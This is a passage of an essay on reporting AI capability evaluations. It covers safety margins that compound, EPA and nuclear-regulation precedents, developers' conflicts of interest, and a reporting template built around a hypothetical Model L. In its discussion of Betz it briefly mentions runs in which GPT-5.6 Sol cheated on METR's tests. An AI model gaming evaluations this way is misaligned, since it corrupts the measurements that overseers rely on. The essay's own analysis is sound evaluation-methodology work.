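The choice of method and the interpretation of the results raise the same problem. The study had about 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, it would cause half an extra case on average, which is too few to detect. Some scientists took the lack of a visible effect at that dose as a sign that low doses are safe, while others thought the study was too small to tell. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did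 not, such as the United States.

In Douglas's account, the costs of error affect how much evidence scientists should require, but they are never evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe a claim just because it would be convenient.

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid most of these choices by hedging what they report. They can give a range instead of classifying every ambiguous case one way, repeat the analysis with several models, and state results conditionally. His example is the UN climate panel's (IPCC) guidance to its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to a quantity with a full probability distribution, and suggests what kind of statement each level supports. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published a separate time horizon for each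 way of treating the runs in which the model cheated.

Betz argues that scientists can always weaken a claim until it is practically certain. But a claim can become too weak to use, as when a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims for its readers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also thinks that, for practical reasons, scientific advisers must make value judgements. If a regulator's form has space for only one number, for example, somebody has to choose it.

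### What readers can change later

Jeffrey seems right about the last step of an evaluation, because testers who publish a full distribution don't have to choose a percentile for anyone. For the earlier steps, how well Betz's advice works depends on whether readers can undo what the testers did.

Suppose Model L succeeds in 80 of 200 runs. Another 20 runs fail because of obvious bugs, and 30 more fail for reasons that might or might not count as easy to fix. The testers repair all 50, and the model then succeeds in every one. They can report scores of 40% with no repairs, 50% with only the obvious ones and 65% with all of them, and each reader can choose which to use. If they had left the 30 doubtful runs alone, nobody could work out the 65%. Testers in doubt should therefore make the repair and report the score with and without it, if they have the resources.

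Testers can more easily leave ambiguous runs undecided. If seven reviewers judge whether a run was a genuine success, the testers can publish the votes instead of only the majority's verdict. A cautious safety reviewer might then count any run with at least two votes as a success, while a forecaster might count a run with four votes as four-sevenths of a success. Hiding the model's name from the seven reviewers would reduce bias, though a distinctive way of cheating might reveal which model it was, just as the liver damage revealed the dose.

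This approach also has limits, because ten independent yes-or-no choices about scoring would produce 1,024 versions of the result. No regulator will read them all, so the testers have to select a few, preferably those that change the estimate most.

The decision to stop eliciting is much harder to leave to the decision-maker, because a report can't include runs that nobody made. Scores at several levels of effort help readers extrapolate, but they don't show how the model would perform with a harness that nobody tried. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, taking account of the model's risk and the developer's size. It also considers how far the developer's constraints are self-inflicted. For example, a developer that schedules a launch for the week after training ends has created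 its own shortage of time.

The choice of tasks has the same problem. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests, treats deciding which tasks matter enough to include as an ethical risk. A regulator can give some tasks in a test more weight, but cannot learn about laboratory work from a test that covers only programming.

| Choice | Can a reader change it afterwards? | What the testers can publish |
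|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Yes | The full distribution |
| Scoring of ambiguous runs | Mostly | Reviewers' votes and the score under each main rule |
| Repair of failed runs | Only if the testers made the repair | Scores with and without it |
| Choice of tasks | Only by reweighting those in the test | Results for each type of task |
| When to stop eliciting | No | Scores at several levels of effort |

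The decision-maker therefore needs a say in the tasks and the level of effort before testing starts.

### How separate margins compound

When several people each add a margin, the total is usually larger than any of them intended. Suppose an estimate is the product of three independent factors, such as the measured horizon, an allowance for better elicitation and an allowance for later improvement. Each factor is log-normally distributed, and its logarithm has the same standard deviation, s. Three teams each report the 95th percentile of their factor, which is 1.645s above the median on the log scale.

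Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the combined margin is 3 × 1.645s, or 4.93s. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × s, or 1.73s, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined margin is therefore 2.85 standard deviations, which puts the estimate at about the 99.8th percentile of the product.

| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher | Cost ratio this would suit |
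|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 455 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 8,500 |

So three teams that all think a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm together produce an estimate suited to someone who thinks a miss is about 455 times as bad.

For Model L, the 95th percentile of the horizon under test conditions is 5.8 hours, and the 95th percentile of the elicitation factor is 2.1. Multiplying them gives 12.3 hours, but the 95th percentile of the combined distribution is 8.9 hours. A developer with a 10-hour threshold and a cost ratio of 19 would add safeguards if it used the 12.3-hour figure, although the correct figure, 8.9 hours, is below the threshold.

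The margins compound less if the errors in the factors tend to go in the same direction. For instance, a team that doesn't understand attackers might choose a poor harness and also underestimate how much a better one would add. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, three 95th percentiles multiply to about the 98th percentile of the product. If the correlation is perfect, they multiply to exactly the 95th, so setting the margins separately adds no excess caution.

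### Environmental and nuclear regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem when it estimated cancer risks. Its guidelines of September 1986 aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk, not a best estimate. In the same year, Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how caution entered at nearly every stage:

- **Emissions:** The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its early estimate of benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant was about five times its final one.
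- **Exposure:** Its figure for the most exposed person assumed that somebody spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, without ever leaving for work or school.
- **Effect of a dose:** It replaced the best-fitting estimate of the effect of low doses with a 95% upper limit, which usually doubled or tripled the risk. It then converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates from mouse data about 13-fold.

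If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an agency doubles the expected value of each, its estimate is 32 times too high. In practice, estimates could vary far more. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered only two possible values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that the size of the exaggeration varied from one risk to another, so agencies could focus on the wrong ones. The same could happen with AI models. Suppose the three factors each have a standard deviation of 0.4. A team that takes the 95th percentile of each multiplies its median by 7.2, while a team that adds one 95% margin at the end multiplies its median by 3.1. The first team would report 14.4 hours for a model with a median of 2 hours, and the second would report 12.5 hours for a model with a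 median of 4 hours, so the weaker model would look more dangerous.

The senior officials who chose the regulations rarely saw the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one. In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had recommended a clear separation between assessing risks and managing them. The Mercatus Center (2012), a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, complained that the line had become increasingly blurred. However, in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the head of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputes Congress's view that risk experts are overcautious. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that nobody could tell which assumptions about perchloroethylene were best, but their argument about compounding doesn't depend on knowing this.

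Nuclear regulation has gone further towards separating the estimate from the margin. A company that runs a US reactor must show that the emergency cooling system would cope if the reactor lost its coolant. Appendix K of the regulations sets out the older method, which uses conservative models that tend to overestimate how hot the metal casing around the fuel would get. In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let companies use statistical analysis to relax the margins that the rules did not strictly require. In its final rule, NRC (1988) concluded that the prescribed methods were "highly conservative" and that real temperatures would be much lower.

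Since then, companies have been able to choose a realistic model instead. The current rule, on the federal regulations website eCFR, requires them to compare the model with experiments and estimate its uncertainty. They must then show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the safety limits, so they add the caution at the end, where everyone can see it.

The old method has survived alongside the new one. NRC (1999) reported that most evaluations still used Appendix K more than ten years after the change, and eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* shows that it was still in force in August 2026. Realistic models became possible only after large experimental programmes had shown how reactors behave when they lose coolant. AI testers have no comparable body of evidence about how much capability their elicitation misses.

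### Built-in margins and interested parties

Some people defend building caution into the estimate because decision-makers may ignore anything more complicated than a single number. If decision-makers look only at the central figure, a well-calibrated interval won't make their decisions safer. Betz notes that the two philosophers who raise a related worry, that officials will ignore advice that is too nuanced, give no detailed evidence for it. Even if the worry is justified, testers can put the percentile the regulator chose in the headline and the median beside it. A regulator who reads only the headline still gets a cautious number, and other readers can see how cautious it is.

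A more serious reason is that developers who test their own models have an interest in low results. They can leave doubtful failures unrepaired, score ambiguous runs strictly and stop eliciting early, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. A margin that the developer chooses is poor protection against this. If weak elicitation halves the measured horizon, adding a 50% margin raises it to only three-quarters of what a good test would have found, so the estimate would look cautious but still be too low.

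An episode at the EPA shows what can happen when the people who assess a risk answer to the people who must act on it. *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk* (Mayo, 1988) describes how the agency's staff prepared an assessment of formaldehyde that supported priority action. After a change of government, new officials revised the assessment instead of signing it. They deleted the highest risk estimates, gave less weight to studies that had found cancer in rats, and emphasised studies of people that had found none. If the officials thought regulation would cost too much, they could have said so and left the estimates alone. Because the original assessment survived, outsiders could see what the officials had changed.

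If the evaluator is competent and honest, it is better to add one explicit margin at the end. This avoids compounding margins and lets people with different cost ratios use the same test. When the evaluator has a stake in the result, an outside body needs to set the margin and control the earlier choices that a margin can't correct.

### A workable division of labour

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting with the decision that an evaluation will inform, then working out the threats, the capabilities they require and the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. The same order suits a division of labour:

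1. Before testing, the decision-maker states the threshold, the cost ratio, the attacker to assume and the effort to spend.
2. The two sides agree on rules for repairs and ambiguous runs.
3. The evaluator reports a full distribution, including its best estimate of what the test missed, and adds nothing for safety.
4. The evaluator publishes a list of close calls and shows how the result would change if they had gone the other way.
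5. The decision-maker applies the percentile that follows from the cost ratio, once, and explains the choice.

An allowance for better elicitation, such as the one that raised Model L's median to 3.9 hours, belongs in the third step because it is meant to make the estimate more accurate. The choice of the 95th percentile depends on the costs of error, so it belongs in the fifth step.

The cost ratio also affects the evaluator's work, since a decision-maker who fears missing a capability needs a more thorough test. This part of Douglas's argument applies however the evaluator reports the results. But the evaluator can take the ratio from the decision-maker instead of inventing one.

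The arrangement is much weaker when the evaluator and the decision-maker are the same company. A developer pays for a false alarm itself, while most of the harm from a miss may fall on other people. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $250 million of expected harm. The cost ratio for society was 24, so the safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 4%. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, safeguards would save it $25 million, or $15 million after their cost. Its ratio is 1.5, so it gains from adding safeguards only if the chance of danger is above 40%. At 19%, Model L's safeguards are worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Legal liability or damage to the developer's reputation would narrow the gap.

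Separating the company's testing and product teams would help a little, but both would still report to the same managers. It would help more if the company gave an outsider its rules and cost ratio before testing, and kept the testers' first estimate so that later changes were visible. An outside evaluator could also read the transcripts and repeat some of the elicitation. Even then, the evaluator may depend on the company, as METR did when it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI and gave OpenAI the right to approve its report.

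Nuclear regulation suggests a further safeguard, because reactor companies also carry out their own analyses. An AI regulator could set a large default margin and let developers use a smaller margin if they could justify their own estimates of what their tests miss. Developers would then have a reason to measure their elicitation gaps. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and its default would at first be largely a guess.

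## Reporting an estimate so that readers do not take it for the other kind

The regulator who asked for Model L's 8.9 hours knows that the figure is a 95th percentile and includes an allowance for better elicitation. Someone who later sees the number in a news story may know neither. Readers who have to guess the kind of estimate can mistake an upper bound for an unbiased estimate or the reverse, and there are documented cases of both.

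### A low score read as a ceiling

Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, from one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Readers who took the first figure as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five.

Academic papers encourage this mistake when they test a weak set-up and then draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* tries to measure how common this is. The study searched a scholarly database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and used an AI model to identify 18,574 that evaluated language models. Where possible, it compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between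 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, the audit assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if testing happened on the day of publication and 3.83 points if it happened a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may be unusual, because medical researchers give dates far more often than researchers who study coding. The typical paper seems to test a model behind the best available, but the true gap could be about a third of the headline figure.

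The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts (95% range 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. Few papers gave readers enough detail to correct for this. Among papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts said whether the reasoning mode was on.

The audit shows that many papers claim more than they tested, but it doesn't show that the pessimistic papers are wrong. The researchers didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. An old model may fail at something that the newest one can't do either. The researchers had also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions, but they found no clear difference.

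To illustrate how much the set-up could matter, the researchers start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They apply nine downgrades, such as weaker reasoning and no tools, and arrive at 9.9%. This is closer to a thought experiment than a measurement, because six of the nine steps are estimates based on other comparisons, and the three measured steps also switch to a different model.

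### A worst-case figure read as typical

The opposite mistake is to treat an upper bound as a best estimate. Senior officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency risked this when they received an upper bound on a cancer risk without the most likely figure.

A similar confusion followed the release of GPT-6 Astra, when many news reports compared its ARC-AGI-3 score, achieved using OpenAI's memory features, with an older model's score achieved without them. Lenient scoring can also make a worst case look typical. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated judge rated 40% of attempts to misuse one older model as successful, but a person who checked found no usable harmful content in any of them.

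The simplest way to prevent this confusion is to publish the typical and the extreme result together. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases. The mean describes the model's usual performance, while the maximum may reveal a rare but dangerous answer. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers need to know how many there were.

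### "Cannot rule out" read as "can"

Some tests can show that a model lacks a capability but not that it has it. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but one that scores higher may or may not have it, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

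Suppose there is a 19% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that 95% of models with the capability and two-thirds of those without it would score above a test's threshold. A score below the threshold reduces the chance that the model has the capability to about 3%, but a score above it raises the chance only to 25%. After a high score, the developer can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" the capability. A reader who takes this to mean that the model has the capability will be wrong three times out of four.

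A summary can easily leave out whether an estimate is an upper bound or unbiased. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded in a 2025 comparison of eight developers that GPT-5 "is treated as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The entry is accurate but leaves out OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution. The same comparison describes a clearer practice at Google DeepMind, though a probability would be clearer still. The company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning line for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the capability level itself.

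### "Conservative" with no direction

*Frontier Lag* also shows how confusing the word "conservative" can be. It counts a paper as a "compound failure" if the paper tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, left out important details of elicitation, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. It reports compound failures in 8.9% of the papers where such a comparison would be expected, and calls this figure "conservatively biased", meaning that it is probably too low. A safety reviewer used to conservative upper bounds could easily take the phrase to mean that the figure is too high.

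The rate is less certain to be too low than "conservatively biased" suggests. The researchers defined two of the three failings strictly, which lowers the rate. If either a general conclusion or a missing comparison with people had been enough for the third failing, the rate would be up to 36.8%. For elicitation, however, any one of three omissions was enough, which raises the rate. The researchers also acknowledge that mistakes in selecting papers could bias it either way. They could have informed readers better by writing that the rate is "probably too low, because we used strict definitions for two of the three failings".

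### What developers' reports leave unexplained

In 2025, critics complained that AI developers published the results of dangerous-capability tests without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, said several biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. On three of the four tests, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why it still considered the model below its threshold, or what score would have put it above.

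Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked this more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. On the test where each report scored best, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, the o3 report 11 of 20 and the Opus 4 report 11 of 23. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the specific results that would have overturned its conclusion.

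Missing context can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The Future of Life Institute credits Google's report with including human baselines, so it and Reed and colleagues may have reviewed different versions of the report or defined a baseline differently.

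A test's format can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. On a harder version that required them to choose every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier test may have been unable to show the difference. The test's designers published their recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

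Developers have some good reasons to leave things out of their reports. Details of a weapons test might help an attacker, and safety teams often write under severe time pressure. STREAM allows developers to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Reed and colleagues sent their gradings to the three companies and considered any objections before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, endorses part of the criticism in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which recommends including an example question with any hazardous details removed.

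The industry has shown little sign of improvement since then. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, three of the eight developers mentioned no tests of biological capabilities, and five mentioned no tests of automated AI research. *Frontier Lag* cites the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, which found that the average score on an index of developers' transparency had fallen from 58 to 40. The transparency index covers much more than capability tests. Anthropic's regular risk reports are useful, but Anterola and colleagues object that the company no longer says in advance which results would cross a threshold. If they are right, outsiders still face the difficulty that critics described in 2025.

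### Inferring the rule from a track record

If testers don't say whether they report medians or upper bounds, readers may be able to infer it from the testers' track record. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) presents a method for doing this from a series of forecasts and outcomes.

The basic idea is to count how often the outcome is at or below the forecast. For someone who always reports the 95th percentile, this should happen about 95% of the time. Let X be the forecast, Y the outcome and τ the percentile written as a fraction. Then the average of

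1(Y ≤ X) − τ

should be zero, where 1(Y ≤ X) is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 if it is above. The average should still be zero after weighting each case by anything the forecaster knew at the time. This second condition can reveal that a forecaster is more cautious in some situations than in others.

Suppose a team publishes time horizons for 40 models, and much better tests later show that the true horizon was at or below the estimate for all 20 models with public weights but only 10 of the 20 others. The team probably gave upper bounds for the first group and medians for the second. If readers looked only at the total, 30 of 40, they might take every estimate for a 75th percentile, which would be wrong for both groups.

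Schmidt and colleagues applied their method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to rainfall forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both sets of forecasts tended to exaggerate when an extreme outcome seemed likely. People commonly read such forecasts as averages, which would mislead them when the stakes were highest.

The method assumes that forecasters make the best use of whatever information they have. Without this assumption, a team that overestimates by mistake could look the same as one that deliberately reports a high percentile. Nor can the method recover the forecaster's full loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast. For example, if φ is any smooth, strictly convex function, the loss

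φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

is lowest on average when the forecast x is the mean. Squared error is the special case φ(y) = y². A track record of means therefore cannot show which of these losses the forecaster had in mind. If every distribution is symmetrical, it cannot even distinguish means from medians.

A reader can infer almost nothing from a single score about whether it is an upper bound or an unbiased estimate. Learning later that the true value was lower would not settle the question, because the true value can fall below a median, a 95th percentile or almost any other percentile. For AI capability, the true value usually stays unknown, because nobody finishes eliciting what a model can do.

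Even a fairly long record leaves a lot of doubt about which percentile the testers report. If the true value was at or below the estimate in 38 of 40 cases, the best guess is the 95th percentile, but the 95% range runs from about the 84th to the 99th. The cost ratio could then be anything from about 5 to 70. Few AI testers have published 40 estimates with one method, and fewer have learned the true values for all of them. Testers can state their rule much more easily than readers can infer it from the record.

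### A reporting template

A report can prevent most of these misreadings by covering seven items. The table compares them with the requirements of STREAM and of VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that *Frontier Lag* proposes for academic papers.

| Item | What to state | STREAM | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Model version, tasks, user, attempts and rule of success | Mostly | Partly: exact version, test date and runs per task |
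| Elicitation effort | Tools, harness, prompts, fine-tuning, budget and treatment of refusals | Yes | Mostly: reasoning, tools, harness and prompts |
| Kind of estimate | Mean, median, maximum, demonstrated lower bound or named percentile | Partly: the choice of statistic and a reason | No separate item |
| Central value and interval | Both, with the sources of error that the interval covers | Yes, for statistical error | No separate item |
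| Margin and its reason | Its size, what it allows for and who added it | No | No |
| Intended decision | The choice and the threshold that the estimate serves | Partly: the threat and the scores that would settle it | No separate item |
| Decisions it should not inform | Uses for which the number would mislead | Partly: limits of the test | Partly: caveats on the conclusion |

Both standards help readers judge how testers produced a score, but neither covers whether the score already includes a safety margin. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion without disclosing a margin, and a regulator could then add a second one by mistake.

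The template supplements STREAM, which also covers how testers graded answers and how people performed on the same test. Testers reporting to a safety reviewer should also state what evidence would overturn their conclusion, which is another STREAM criterion. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could describe a badly flawed test in full detail and score well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe.

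VERSIO-AI is quicker to apply. Its proposers want journals to reject a paper without review unless it states the exact model version, the level of AI its claims are about, and whether any reasoning mode was on. They estimate that these details would take about two sentences. They have not settled the rule, however, because a separate specification requires the model version and the test date instead.

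### Three reports on Model L

The testers now write up Model L for a safety reviewer, a forecaster and a manager. All the reports use the same test, model version, tasks, harness and budget, with one attempt per task. Suppose Model L's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as Model K's is, and is equally uncertain.

| Item | For the safety reviewer | For the forecaster | For the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
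| Headline | 8.9 hours | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| Estimand | 50% horizon with better elicitation | 50% horizon as tested | 80% horizon as tested |
| Kind of estimate | Upper bound (95th percentile) | Median | Deliberately low (10th percentile) |
| Central value and 90% interval | 3.9 hours (1.7 to 8.9) | 3 hours (1.6 to 5.8) | 45 minutes (23 to 87) |
| Margin and its reason | About 1.3 times for untried methods, then the 95th percentile because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm | None | 10th percentile because an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate |
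| Intended decision | Whether to require safeguards at the 6-hour threshold | When models will reach longer horizons | Which tasks to hand over, with a person checking the results |
| Not for | Trends or delegating work | Safety thresholds or delegating work | Safety thresholds or trends |

A reviewer who used the forecaster's report would see a median of 3 hours and probably let the model proceed without safeguards. Even the top of the interval, 5.8 hours, is below the 6-hour threshold, because the interval doesn't account for better elicitation. With better elicitation included, the model has a 19% chance of exceeding the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, proceeding without safeguards has an expected loss equal to 3.6 false alarms, compared with 0.8 for adding them. The manager's figure of 27 minutes would be even more misleading, and might persuade the reviewer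 that the model needed no further testing.

With horizons doubling every four months, the forecaster's 3 hours gives a wait of 16 months until the horizon reaches 48 hours. The reviewer's 8.9 hours would give about 10 months, and the manager's 27 minutes would give about 27 months. The error is worse if the forecaster also estimates the growth rate from a mixture of reports. If last year's best model had a median horizon of 22.5 minutes, comparing it with 8.9 hours would suggest a doubling time of 2.6 months and a wait of about 6 months.

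The manager might take the reviewer's 8.9 hours to mean that Model L can handle a full day's work. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the model would complete only about 27% of 8-hour tasks. Even at the forecaster's 3 hours, it would fail half the time.

The testers could publish all of this in one document, with a separate summary for each group of readers. *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting format proposed in 2026, similarly presents the same results differently to researchers and other readers. Its developers applied it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting.

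### Questions for an incomplete report

When a report leaves these items out, a reader can ask the testers:

- **Which model version, tasks, harness and number of attempts does the score describe?** Until this is clear, nobody can safely compare the score with a threshold or another model's result.
- **How hard did the testers try to make the model succeed, and did it refuse any tasks?** If they can't say, a low score is weak evidence of inability.
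- **Is the number a mean, a median, a maximum or a percentile?** "Best estimate" is not a full answer.
- **What does the interval cover?** If it covers only chance variation in the tasks, the true uncertainty is larger.
- **Has anyone already added a margin, and for what?**
- **If the estimate is "conservative", is it more likely to be too high or too low?**
- **If the testers "cannot rule out" a capability, how likely do they think it is?** An answer of 2% and one of 60% could call for very different responses.
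- **What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the testers decide this before they saw the scores?**
- **Which decision did the testers have in mind, and for which would they advise against using the number?**
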